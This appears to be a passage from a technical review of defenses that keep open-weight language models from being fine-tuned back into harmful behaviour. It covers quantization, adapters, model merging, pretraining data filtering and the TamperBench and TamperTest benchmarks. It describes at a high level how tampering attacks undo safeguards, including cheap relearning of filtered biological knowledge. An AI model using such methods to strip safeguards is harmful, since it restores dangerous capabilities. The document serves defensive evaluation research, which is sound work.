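Like Aarau, the clinic would probably combine LoRA with quantization, training a 16-bit adapter on top of 4-bit weights. *DurableUn* (2026) studied a similar combination with seven unlearning methods on TOFU, a benchmark about fictional authors. Rounding to 8 bits restored nothing, but rounding to 4 bits brought back unlearned answers, and the most effective unlearning method was also the most fragile. The table covers only one random seed, and the paper notes that a model behaves differently after its adapter is merged into its weights. An auditor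 would therefore have to test the model in the exact form people will use.

### Old adapters on new weights

A hospital that trained an adapter on the undefended model may want to keep using it after the developer releases a defended version. Whether the adapter still works depends on how the defense changed the weights.

Take the model with two weights, $u$ and $v$, whose output is $uv$. With $u = v = 1$, an adapter that adds 0.1 to $u$ raises the output from 1 to 1.1. Now suppose a defense rescales the weights to $u = 0.0001$ and $v = 10{,}000$, which leaves the output at 1. The same adapter now produces

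$$(0.0001 + 0.1) \times 10{,}000 = 1{,}001$$

An adapter that added 0.1 to $v$ instead would produce 1.00001, so almost none of its effect would remain. Both versions of the model give the same answers without an adapter, so a benchmark run without one would not reveal the problem.

SpecDef is kinder to old adapters than this example suggests. If $W'$ is a treated matrix, $C$ the layer added after it and $P$ the adapter's change, the result is

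$$C(W' + P) = W + CP$$

$C$ shrinks 25 directions and leaves the others unchanged, so the old adapter would lose any part of its effect that lies along those directions in the five treated layers. The rest should still work. This is only a calculation, and it ignores limited numerical precision. Reusing an old adapter would also help only hospitals that already have one, because training a new one on the SpecDef model diverges.

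DLR-Lock is likely to cause more trouble because it replaces a model's MLPs with stacks of thin layers. An adapter for one of the original MLP matrices would have nothing to attach to, although adapters for the attention layers might still work.

Methods such as TAR and SEAM change a model's weights but keep its structure. An old adapter should still work fairly well if the change is small, or if it hardly affects the gradients on the hospital's task. No one seems to have published tests of old adapters on any defended language model. Such a test would be easy to run because the user has already trained the adapter.

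### What merging does to a safeguard

The basic form of merging adds up weight changes. If $\theta_0$ is the shared starting model and $\theta_1, \theta_2, \dots$ are fine-tuned versions of it, then

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_0)$$

where the user chooses the weights $\lambda_i$. Now suppose a defense moves the starting model by $d$, and a hospital merges a model trained from the defended version with another trained from the undefended one. With equal weights of 0.5, the merged model contains only half of $d$. If both models come from the defended version, it contains all of $d$.

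A defense halved by merging may or may not still be useful. LoX extends the safety training along each of its main directions from 1 unit to 2.25, so an equal merge with the model from before safety training would leave 1.125 units, slightly more than an ordinary safety-trained model has. There is no similar reason to expect the safeguards from TAR or SEAM to survive an equal merge, because both depend on how the loss behaves around the released weights.

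Averaging a SpecDef model with an ordinary one would probably ruin it. Suppose SpecDef has raised a singular value from 10 to 100,000, and its added layer multiplies the result by 0.0001. The ordinary model has no such layer, which is equivalent to multiplying by 1. Averaging both parts gives

$$\frac{100{,}000 + 10}{2} \times \frac{0.0001 + 1}{2} \approx 25{,}005$$

so the output in that direction is about 2,500 times too large. Many merging tools would simply refuse, because the two models have different numbers of layers. Adding another model's weight change to the SpecDef model should work much better, for the same reason that an old adapter does.

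Researchers have tested merging mainly on models with ordinary safety training. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) merged all ten pairs of five task-specific models and measured how often they complied with plainly worded harmful requests. Compliance stayed near zero across merging methods, so combining safe models needn't make them unsafe. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) cites a 2024 paper by Hammoud and colleagues whose title, *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, suggests that a single unsafe model can make the merged model unsafe. Users who merge models from strangers often can't tell which ones are safe.

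Merging a safety-trained model with its own base model weakens some safeguards. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested this on Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, varying the mix from 10% to 90%. As the base model's share grew, scores on a test of toxic language fell towards the base model's level. Scores on hazardous knowledge barely changed, staying between 60% and 62% for Qwen. This is unsurprising because nobody had removed that knowledge from either version.

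The paper argues that such merges add no new risk because anyone can already download the base model. That is a fair point for these two models, but it wouldn't apply if a developer had published only a defended version. There would then be no undefended base model to merge with, although a closely related model that still had the knowledge might work.

Merging can also preserve a fine-tuned model's safety. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such method, SafeMERGE, which merges selected layers. It also warns that the same arithmetic on model weights can remove safety training. In medicine, it describes combining clinical expertise with intact safeguards as an open problem.

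Some developers want to prevent merging, usually to protect their work from copying. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) proposes a way to make a protected LoRA adapter fail when merged with others. In its experiments, an earlier protection, PaRaMS, hardly affected accuracy when one protected adapter was merged with seven unprotected ones using standard methods. If a method designed to prevent merging has so little effect, a safety defense that doesn't change the model's structure may not prevent it by accident. However, the experiments measured task accuracy, not safety, and used ordinary base models.

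The table shows how each kind of defense fares under these operations. "Measured" includes tests that used only harmful data, and the cell notes where this is the case. "Inferred" means that the result follows from how the method works but hasn't been tested directly. "None found" means that no published result turned up, though someone may have run the test.

| Defense | 4-bit quantization | Training a new LoRA adapter | Reusing an old adapter | Merging |
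|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | None found | Measured: normal learning, but refusals can weaken | None found | Measured: refusals survive among safe models; toxicity scores worsen when merged with the base |
| Gradient ascent or NPO unlearning | Measured: removed text often returns, though not in every study | Measured for NPO: normal accuracy | None found | None found |
| Unlearning of hazardous knowledge | Measured: mostly stable | None found | None found | None found |
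| TAR | None found | Measured with harmful data: uneven resistance | Inferred: depends on how far the weights moved | Inferred: uncertain if a partner is undefended |
| PATCHER | None found | Measured: lower maths accuracy than full fine-tuning | None found | None found |
| SEAM | None found | Measured with harmful data: trap barely reacts | Inferred: depends on how far the weights moved | Inferred: uncertain if a partner is undefended |
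| CTRAP | None found | Measured: normal accuracy on short tasks | None found | None found |
| SpecDef | Measured as an attack: numerical stability lost | Measured with harmful data: diverges; inferred for harmless data | Inferred: mostly works | Inferred: averaging fails, adding changes mostly works |
| DLR-Lock | None found | None found | Inferred: MLP adapters no longer fit | Inferred: fails for MLP layers |

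## Filtering the training data instead of obstructing later training

A developer who leaves hazardous material out of the training data doesn't have to make later training difficult. An attacker has to teach the model the missing subject, while users with other tasks should be able to train it as they would any other model. Researchers have tested how well filtered models resist relearning the subject much more thoroughly than how easily they can be trained for other tasks. Among honest users, specialists in the filtered field lose the most because they need the same knowledge as the attacker.

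### Why missing knowledge is slow to restore

Training on thirty examples brought back most harmful answers in the models that Orgad and colleagues pruned, because the knowledge was still in the weights. Thirty examples can't teach a model thousands of facts it never learned, so someone has to find text containing those facts and train on it until the model can recall them. A higher learning rate may shorten the training, but the text is still needed.

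Filtering offers less protection if the model already knows most of the subject. A model that understands ordinary virology well, for example, may lack only a few facts.

Filtering shouldn't obstruct fine-tuning on permitted tasks, because it isn't designed to raise curvature or to set harmful and benign gradients against each other. Its effects should also survive 4-bit quantization, since there is no small unlearning update for rounding to erase. These predictions have an exception. A filtered model comes from its own pretraining run, so an adapter trained on an unfiltered version probably won't work on it, and averaging the two models' weights would probably produce nonsense.

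### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some with and some without text related to biological threats. They used a language model to extract a blocklist of terms from 24,453 biosecurity documents. A text search then flagged every document containing at least two of the terms, about 8% of the pretraining data. A small classifier could then check the flagged documents and clear the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

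The stronger of the two filters removed every document the blocklist flagged, without using the classifier. The weaker one used the classifier only in the last phase of training, which reduced the share of documents removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5.0%. All the models were trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered ones repeated some text to replace what had been removed.

O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability outside biology on tests covering 53 of the 57 MMLU subjects, common sense, reading and everyday inference. That result doesn't cover ordinary biology, where a blocklist containing words like "pathogen" is most likely to do damage. The models were also fairly weak for their size, because the researchers trained them only until the unfiltered one could answer half of the biosecurity questions. The tests would therefore have missed any loss that appears only in more capable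 models. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) also reported in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that their filter preserved useful abilities. It lowered accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to chance, so the removal was far from complete.

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biosecurity text, over ten times as much as the post-training defenses in the comparison. The result depends heavily on the test, since a filtered model in Rosati and colleagues' comparison relearned within 126 steps at one learning rate. A 10,000-step run is also cheap, at roughly $50 of computing time. O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be a bigger obstacle than computing, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material may be harder to assemble.

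Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found a smaller advantage for filtering whole documents. They filtered out medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while trying to keep biology, and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. To match an unfiltered model on medical text, the largest document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens as a model unlearned with RMU.

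Removing individual tokens worked much better than removing whole documents. The model then needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model. Before any fine-tuning, its loss on medical text matched that of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. A token filter can remove a single paragraph on disease from a document about farming and keep the rest.

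### Viral proteins and an $80 recovery

In October 2026, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, in a collaboration that included the UK AI Security Institute, reached a less favorable conclusion about durability in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, much as other language models learn from words. The researchers trained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, based on the widely used ESM-2 design. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of about 50 million sequences. A narrower one removed only the viral proteins, 0.9% of the total.

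Filtering mainly worsened predictions on viral proteins. The narrower filter raised the largest model's loss on them by 0.173, meaning the typical probability it gave to the correct amino acid fell by about 16%. The loss on other proteins changed by no more than 0.008 at any model size. But among the viral families with enough test sequences, one accounted for about 78% of the damage, so the filter had little effect on the model's performance on many of the others.

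Fine-tuning on the withheld sequences restored average performance on viral proteins at every model size. The most expensive recovery, for the 3-billion-parameter model, cost an estimated $47 to $79 in computing time. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering was moderately effective but not durable against someone with modest resources and the relevant data. Scale, an AI company, similarly reports from joint research with Princeton and others that harmful knowledge could persist inside biological models despite filtering and be recovered with common techniques.

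The computing bills for the protein result and *Deep Ignorance* are about the same, although the findings sound like opposites. They differ mainly in the data. Most of the relevant protein sequences are public and already in the form that training requires, and the $79 excludes the cost of finding and preparing them. For a language model, someone has to collect suitable text and judge whether it is correct. The protein test is also more direct because it scores the model on predicting amino acids, which is what it was trained to do, while a language model has to learn facts from prose well enough to answer questions about them.

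It isn't clear that filtering will be harder to undo in larger language models. Maiwald and colleagues' larger protein models took more compute to restore and needed more tokens as a share of their pretraining data. Rathi and Radford found that this share fell as their language models grew. The results may differ partly because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining data, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every size the same amount.

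### Direct tests of permitted training

O'Brien and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning attack with ordinary Wikipedia text to test the effect of harmless fine-tuning. The filtered models' knowledge of biological threats did not improve, whereas circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its hidden states on hazardous text, quickly stopped working. This is good evidence that filtering holds up under harmless fine-tuning, at least when the new data are unrelated to the subject that was filtered out. It doesn't show whether the filtered models learned from the Wikipedia text as quickly as the unfiltered one.

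Maiwald and colleagues came closer to testing trainability. They used LoRA to teach filtered and unfiltered 3-billion-parameter models to rank mutations by their measured effects, using 122 sets of laboratory results on non-viral proteins. After 3,000 steps, the two models ranked mutations in new non-viral proteins about equally well, with rank correlations that differed by only about 0.01 (1 is perfect agreement). At the first check, after 500 steps, the filtered model had already passed the unfiltered model's starting score. These results are consistent with filtering leaving permitted training unaffected, but they come from a single task at a single learning rate, and from proteins instead of text.

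The same training raised the filtered model's score on viral proteins from 0.141 to 0.214, and the unfiltered model's from about 0.257 to 0.305. Since both improved, most of the filtered model's gain probably came from getting better at ranking mutations in general. The gap between the two models narrowed only from 0.116 to 0.091. The filtered model's gain closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score, but that comparison overstates the erosion because it leaves out the unfiltered model's own improvement.

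Evidence from language models on permitted tasks is mixed. Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models to answer multiple-choice questions. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on non-scientific subjects and on science outside biology and medicine, but token filtering slightly lowered biology scores. The filtered models could also be trained for chat, with no major loss on general instructions.

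Refusal training exposed a weakness of document filtering. Rathi and Radford trained each chat model to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones, so it had not learned the distinction properly. The token-filtered model, whose training data had medical tokens removed, refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The filtering method can therefore affect how well a model learns something new.

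Simple classifiers built on the hidden states of models trained with medical text filtered out could separate medical from non-medical text almost as well as with an unfiltered model, but they were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A hospital sorting referrals between departments would need that kind of distinction.

### Filtering errors and removable weights

A filter that misses hazardous text leaves some of the hazardous knowledge in the model, while one that removes too much weakens the model's knowledge of related subjects. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their filter's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Developers can compensate by removing even slightly suspicious text, but in the same study more aggressive filters also raised the loss on text the model was supposed to learn.

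A cautious filter can flag many harmless documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* had a precision of 44% at the setting that caught 98% of the hazardous documents, which means that 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless.

Shilov and colleagues propose knowledge localization, which keeps the hazardous text in training but confines what the model learns from it to weights that the developer can delete. Their method, SGTM, divides the weights into a removable part $\theta_f$ and a permanent part $\theta_r$. On text labeled hazardous, only the removable part changes:

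$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \eta \nabla_{\theta_f} \mathcal{L}, \qquad \theta_r \leftarrow \theta_r$$

On text labeled safe, the method sets $\theta_f$ to zero while computing the model's output, so the permanent part learns to work alone. Training on text with an uncertain label updates both parts. After training, the developer permanently sets $\theta_f$ to zero.

This method tolerates labeling errors because the removable weights soon specialize. Unlabeled hazardous text then mostly affects those weights, since they already handle the subject. Shilov and colleagues tested this by trying to keep Spanish out of a small model trained on English and Spanish stories. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabeled. After they deleted the removable weights, the model had learned about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabeled Spanish text.

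Another SGTM experiment trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and confined biology to one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units in each layer. The model needed about 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same loss on general subjects. Filtering slightly lowered that loss, because the whole training budget went to the remaining text. On medicine, chemistry and environmental science, SGTM did better than a strict filter that removed those subjects along with biology, but worse than a filter that removed only biology.

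SGTM resisted relearning about as well as filtering. The model took 350 fine-tuning steps to regain its lost biology knowledge, the same as with the strict filter, compared with 325 for the biology-only filter and 50 for RMU. SGTM's main advantage over filtering is therefore that it removes more of the subject when labels are poor. Permitted fine-tuning should work normally once the developer has deleted the weights, but this is a prediction, as it was for filtering.

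### Pretraining again

Filtering is cheap only for a developer who is about to train a new model anyway. Protecting an existing model this way requires retraining it from scratch, and so does correcting a filter that removed too much or too little. At the efficiency and price that Maiwald and colleagues assume, training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens would cost about $75,000 in computing time, and training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would cost about $21 million.

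Supporting several groups of users raises the cost of filtering, because each combination of permitted subjects needs its own filtered model. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) reduce this cost with GRAM, which gives each restricted subject a removable module. They trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialized code. By switching modules on and off, they closely matched five separately filtered models for roughly the cost of training one.

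A developer has to commit most of this money before knowing how well dangerous abilities can be separated from general ones. Thinking Machines Lab, which develops the open-weight Inkling models, calls this an open research question in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026). The lab warns that a capable model might work out the filtered material by general reasoning, and that dangerous knowledge may be too hard to distinguish from ordinary technical knowledge to be removed cleanly.

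Thinking Machines Lab assessed Inkling through its own safety evaluations, testing by four outside organizations, and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the model's most harmful abilities. It concluded that releasing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. Comparing a model with its competitors is useful for a release decision, but it can't show whether the model's dangerous knowledge is separable from its other knowledge. Testing that requires matched models trained with and without the dangerous data, as in *Deep Ignorance*, preferably at the scale of the model the developer intends to release.

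### What specialists have to supply themselves

A vaccine researcher who downloads a model whose training data excluded virology has to collect papers on the subject and train the model on them. An attacker would do the same, and because their data overlaps, the gradients can't be used to distinguish them reliably. If filtering means that the attacker needs ten times as much compute to restore the knowledge, the researcher needs about ten times as much too. The researcher probably has better access to papers, but may have no more computing power.

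Filtering might leave a model with little knowledge of a specialist's field for fine-tuning to build on. Rathi and Radford's models trained on data filtered to remove medical text scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Developers are unlikely to remove all of medicine, but a virologist could find a model filtered for biosecurity almost as unhelpful on some questions.

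Later training can teach a model a subject that was filtered out of its pretraining data. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had trained without the four restricted subjects, using a separate LoRA adapter and about 40 million tokens for each subject. It performed nearly as well as models that had the subject in their pretraining data. In the protein study, a model retrained on the withheld sequences and then fine-tuned on viral and non-viral tasks ended within 0.001 of the unfiltered model on new viral proteins. This helps specialists, provided that none of them republishes the retrained model.

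The clinic could not fill such a gap with its own records. At 500 tokens each, its 1,500 discharge notes would total 750,000 tokens, less than 2% of what Roland and colleagues used for one subject. The notes also record what happened to patients and rarely explain how an infection works.

Putting the missing information in the prompt takes much less work. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models 1,000 questions about biological threats, each with a passage containing the answer, and the models did well. They treat this as a weakness, since an attacker can also supply such passages, and show that adding circuit breaking largely prevents the models from using them. Combining filtering with circuit breaking is safer, but it would also keep the model from answering the vaccine researcher's questions about a paper.

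A developer could instead publish only the reduced version of a model built with SGTM or GRAM and give vetted specialists the complete one. A hospital like Aarau, which has to keep patient records on its own machines, could not use the complete version for those records if it ran only on the developer's servers. The hospital would need its own copy of the weights, and the developer would have to trust it not to leak them.

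## Resistance and usefulness measured under one protocol

Two 2026 benchmarks, TamperBench and TamperTest, compare how much resistance several of these defenses add and how much usefulness they take away, on the same model and in the same tests. On both, TAR made the model more resistant but removed most of its general ability, while most other defenses added little resistance. Neither benchmark measures how well a defended model learns a permitted task.

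### Trade-off curves and dominated settings

Most defenses have a setting that controls their strength, such as the tamper-resistance weight in TAR or the size of the shift in Vaccine. Each value produces a different model, which appears on a chart as one point, with resistance $r$ on one axis and usefulness $u$ on the other. Point $a$ dominates point $b$ if

$$r_a \ge r_b, \qquad u_a \ge u_b$$

and at least one of the two inequalities is strict. A developer has no reason to pick a dominated point. The points that remain form the trade-off curve, and the choice among them depends on how much usefulness the developer will give up for more resistance.

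In Tamirisa and colleagues' biosecurity tests, for example, TAR dominated their version of MLAC because it had higher retain accuracy and lower forget accuracy after attack. It didn't dominate SOPHON, which had even lower forget accuracy after attack, although SOPHON's retain accuracy was barely above chance. A useless model can therefore be on the trade-off curve, so the developer should also set a minimum for usefulness.

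The experiment varying PATCHER's weight $\alpha$ in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* comes closest to a published trade-off curve for a single defense. Over much of the range, resistance rose with $\alpha$ while maths accuracy held steady, so the higher settings roughly dominated the lower ones. But each training run mixed 800 maths problems with 200 harmful examples, and the clinic's data would contain no harmful examples. The chart also doesn't show general ability before fine-tuning.

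### Why scores from separate papers don't fit on one curve

Developers of different defenses rarely measure the same things. *TamperBench* compares the measures used to evaluate TAR, Vaccine, Representation Rerouting (RR) and latent adversarial training (LAT), which trains a model against disturbances to its hidden states. The comparison covers six common measures, and no two of these defenses share any of them. For example, usefulness was measured as MMLU accuracy for TAR and SST2 accuracy for Vaccine.

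The results also depend on the starting model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey with its own experiments, applied Vaccine to several small models and then attacked them by editing their weights directly. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy at sorting news stories was 12.6% with Vaccine and 32.3% without it. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was 55.1% with Vaccine and 51.5% without, so a test on that model alone would show no loss of accuracy from Vaccine.

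Even repeated tests of one model can give different results. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) retested the released RepNoise and TAR models and found that small changes to the set-up, such as a different random seed, could change the results drastically. RepNoise's original test was run five times at each of several learning rates, and at two of those rates the worst run produced a model almost as harmful as the undefended one. Because results for one defense can vary this much between runs, a difference between scores reported in two papers is weak evidence that one defense is better than another.

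### What TamperBench measured

TamperBench tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Five were defended versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct released by the defenses' developers. The study used nine kinds of tampering: six forms of malicious fine-tuning, two of harmless fine-tuning, and one attack on the model's internal representations. For each form of fine-tuning on each model, it tried 40 combinations of training settings.

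They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, in which a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 1 based on whether it complies with a harmful request and how specific and convincing it is. They measured usefulness with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, so guessing scores about 10%. Of the 40 trials, they kept the most harmful one that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth of its starting value.

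Every model scored above 0.74 for harmfulness under at least one kind of tampering. The table compares three versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct. CRL (contrastive representation learning) trains a model to form similar representations of harmful prompts, so that it can't give detailed answers to them. The last column shows a second judge's average score across the malicious attacks. This judge is a smaller model that can run locally.

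| Model | MMLU-Pro before tampering | Worst-case harmfulness | Average harmfulness, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| CRL | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| TAR | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.41 |

TAR lowered worst-case harmfulness by 0.12, partly because the model refused more often. After malicious tampering, the TAR model refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model. But its MMLU-Pro score had already fallen by 27 points before any tampering. According to the main text, 8 of those points were lost to answers in the wrong format, since the model often wrote out an option instead of giving its letter. However, when the researchers had a language model grade the answers by content, the score rose by only 6 points, from 18% to 24%. That regraded score is 14 points above guessing, whereas the undefended model scored 35 points above it.

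The test may not be entirely fair to TAR. The researchers compare TAR's loss with the published loss of the biosecurity model, so they probably tested that version. If so, they measured refusal in a model trained to withhold knowledge.

The limit on lost ability is also meant to exclude broken models, but it does this much less well when the defense has already caused most of the damage. An attack on the undefended model counted only if it left the MMLU-Pro score at about 0.41 or above, while an attack on the TAR model could leave it at 0.16.

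### Seven defenses on three models

The researchers also applied seven defenses themselves to Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, mostly with the settings from the original papers. Booster, CRL, SDD and RSN-Tune, which trains only neurons linked to safety, had little effect. On the Llama Instruct and Qwen models, average harmfulness after malicious attacks with these defenses stayed within 0.04 of the undefended model's. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on the Llama Instruct model and had no effect on the other two.

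T-Vaccine and CTRL, which rewrites training data into more predictable text, reduced general ability the most. The two Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores fell from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, slightly worse than guessing. Average harmfulness after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70.

These low scores are weaker evidence against the methods than they seem. The CTRL model kept repeating the answer to an example question in the prompt, but so did a model that the researchers had fine-tuned on the same data without CTRL's rewriting, so the damage probably came from the data or the training settings. The T-Vaccine model copied examples, stopped early or refused harmless questions. The researchers point out that T-Vaccine's developers measured usefulness only after fine-tuning on a task, so the developers may never have meant the model to work well before that. The RSN-Tune result is also uncertain,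 because the researchers saw no benefit against harmless fine-tuning even when they ran the original code.

TamperBench tests whether harmless fine-tuning erodes a model's safeguards by scoring how harmful the model is after training on 1,350 extracts from books. CRL scored 0.26 and the undefended Llama Instruct model 0.35, where lower is better. CRL therefore seems to help honest users keep their safeguard, but the scores don't show whether either model learned anything from the books. They also reflect a worst case, because the researchers kept the settings that made each model most harmful, while the clinic would keep the ones that produced the best discharge notes.

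MMLU-Pro is a reasonable stand-in for many other abilities. When tampering lowered MMLU-Pro scores by at least 10%, scores for instruction following, conversation, maths and coding also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. But changes in scores on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, were unrelated to changes in MMLU-Pro, so a model with a good MMLU-Pro score may still have lost some of those skills.

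### Searching for better defense settings

A defense may do badly only because its default settings don't suit the model, so the researchers also searched for better settings on all three models, both for Booster and for a simplified TAR that simulates one attack step instead of 64. They tested each setting against a weakened attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, and kept the version that was least harmful afterward.

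In five of the six combinations, the tuned defense lost less general ability than the default one, even though the search aimed only to reduce harmfulness. Booster's loss on Llama 3 8B Instruct, for example, fell from 14 MMLU-Pro points to 8. Harmfulness after the weakened attack generally fell too, so many of the default settings were worse than the tuned ones on both measures. A curve drawn from published defaults would therefore make both defenses look worse than they are.

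The added resistance held only against the weakened attack, where tuning Booster lowered harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3 8B but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the basic Llama model. Against full-strength LoRA fine-tuning, harmfulness was at least 0.82 with every defense, tuned or not. The weakened attack, a short run with 2% harmful data, is closer to an accident than to a determined attack, so the tuned versions might still help a clinic with a few bad examples in its records.

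Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* that immunization often fails when the real attacker differs from the one the developer simulated. PATCHER's results fit this. When the attack used harmful examples from the same collection as the defense, PATCHER's attack success rate on AdvBench was about a third of the rate for plain safety training. With examples from the least familiar collection, the rates were close, at 71.4% for PATCHER and 76.1% for plain safety training. A resistance score is therefore much more informative if it comes from attacks the defense's developer didn't prepare for.

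### TamperTest's single number

TamperBench reports the state of a model at the end of an attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, follow the model through 500 steps of harmful fine-tuning and test it every 100 steps. At step $t$, safety $S(t)$ is the share of WMDP biosecurity questions the model gets wrong, and capability $C(t)$ is its average accuracy on MMLU and two other general tests. The final score averages their product over the run:

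$$\text{TRI} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T S(t)\, C(t)\, dt$$

(The published formula leaves out the division by $T$, but the published scores imply it.) Multiplying at each step matters when safety and capability are high at different times. Suppose safety is 0.9 and capability is 0.1 for the first half of the run, and the values swap for the second half. Both average 0.5, so multiplying the averages would give 0.25. The average of the per-step products is 0.09, which is fairer because the model was never safe and capable at once.

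Phi-3 Mini, a small model without a tamper-resistance defense, scored highest of the 11 models, at 0.358. LAT scored 0.321, an undefended Llama 3.1 8B 0.316, and RR 0.297. TAR scored lowest, at 0.145, though the paper's text gives 0.161. Dahlgren and Muhamed conclude that LAT outperforms the undefended model, but the gap of 0.005 is smaller than the 0.022 by which the undefended model's score moved when the number of examples per training step changed. The defended models are also versions of Llama 3, while the undefended model is Llama 3.1.

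Models with very different levels of safety and capability can get the same combined score. TAR averaged 0.917 for safety and 0.144 for capability, while a model with about 0.38 for each would get the same score. The clinic might find some use for the second model. A safety of 0.917 also means that the TAR model answered only about 8% of four-option questions correctly. Random guessing would get 25% right, so the model was probably failing to give valid answers much of the time. A model that guessed on every test would get a combined score of about $0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.19$, which is higher than TAR's.

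The score also tends to fall as undefended models improve. If a model gets the same share $a$ of hazardous and general questions right throughout, it scores $a(1-a)$, which is 0.24 when $a$ is 60% and 0.16 when $a$ is 80%. The more accurate model is more useful to everyone, including attackers, but its lower score doesn't mean it is easier to tamper with.

The two benchmarks would score a deliberate collapse in opposite ways. SEAM is designed to ruin the model under harmful training. TamperTest would lower SEAM's score for this, although only the attacker ends up with the ruined model. TamperBench would discard the ruined versions for losing too much general ability, so the collapse would count in SEAM's favor. TamperBench's treatment makes more sense for deciding whether to release a model, because capability during harmful training is weak evidence of what an honest user gets.

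### A test with three axes

General ability before fine-tuning doesn't reliably indicate how well a model can be fine-tuned, because a defended model can do well on one and badly on the other. The T-Vaccine version of Llama 3 8B Instruct scored no better than guessing on MMLU-Pro, but when TamperBench checked its implementation of T-Vaccine on Llama 2 7B, the defended model reached 91.2% accuracy on its task after fine-tuning. Conversely, SpecDef would match or beat almost every other defense on both resistance and general ability, but nobody could fine-tune the resulting model.

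A full test would therefore cover resistance, general ability and trainability, which match the three requirements Li and colleagues set for an immunized model. It would start from one recent model, apply each defense at five or more strengths, and compare the results with the undefended model and a version with plain safety training.

**Resistance** would be the smallest number of steps in which any attack pushes harmfulness past a threshold $\phi$:

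$$N = \min_{\text{attack},\,\eta}\; \min\{\,t : f(t) > \phi\,\}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $f(t)$ is harmfulness after $t$ steps. For withheld knowledge, $f$ would be forget accuracy. A trial would count only if the model kept a fixed share of the undefended model's ability, so that a weak starting point didn't loosen the rule. People other than the defense's developer should choose the attacks. The result should also come with a budget, much like the rating for safes that Qi and colleagues describe, which certifies that a safe withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.

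**General ability** would be the model's score before any fine-tuning, with answers graded by content as well as format. The test should include subjects close to those the safeguard covers, such as ordinary microbiology. With 560 questions, the standard error is about 2 points, so detecting a 2-point loss would take several thousand questions.

Testers would measure **trainability** by the slowdown ratio $R$ and report it with the final score and the share of runs that diverge. The tasks should include a new output format, a harder skill such as writing clinical German, and lawful data close to the forbidden subject, such as records of poisoning cases. Testers would train each model with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, searching the settings as thoroughly as they do for attacks. They would then measure the harmfulness of the run with the best task score to show how much of the safeguard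 remains after a typical honest user fine-tunes the model.

The third axis can change which defenses are worth considering, as these invented results show.

| Invented setting | Steps to restore harmful ability | General ability | Slowdown $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 20 | 68 | 1.0 |
| A | 400 | 67 | 6.0 |
| B | 300 | 66 | 1.2 |
| C | 250 | 64 | 1.5 |

A dominates B and C on the first two axes, but it dominates neither when $R$ is included. B is then probably the best choice for a developer whose users fine-tune. C is still a poor choice because B beats it on all three axes. In a real test, one setting should count as better than another only if the gap is larger than the variation between repeated runs.

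The extra work would be manageable. With five strengths, three tasks, two training methods and 20 trials of each combination, each defense would need 600 short runs. By comparison, TamperBench's search over fine-tuning settings used 6,720 runs for its 21 models, including 1,680 runs on harmless data.
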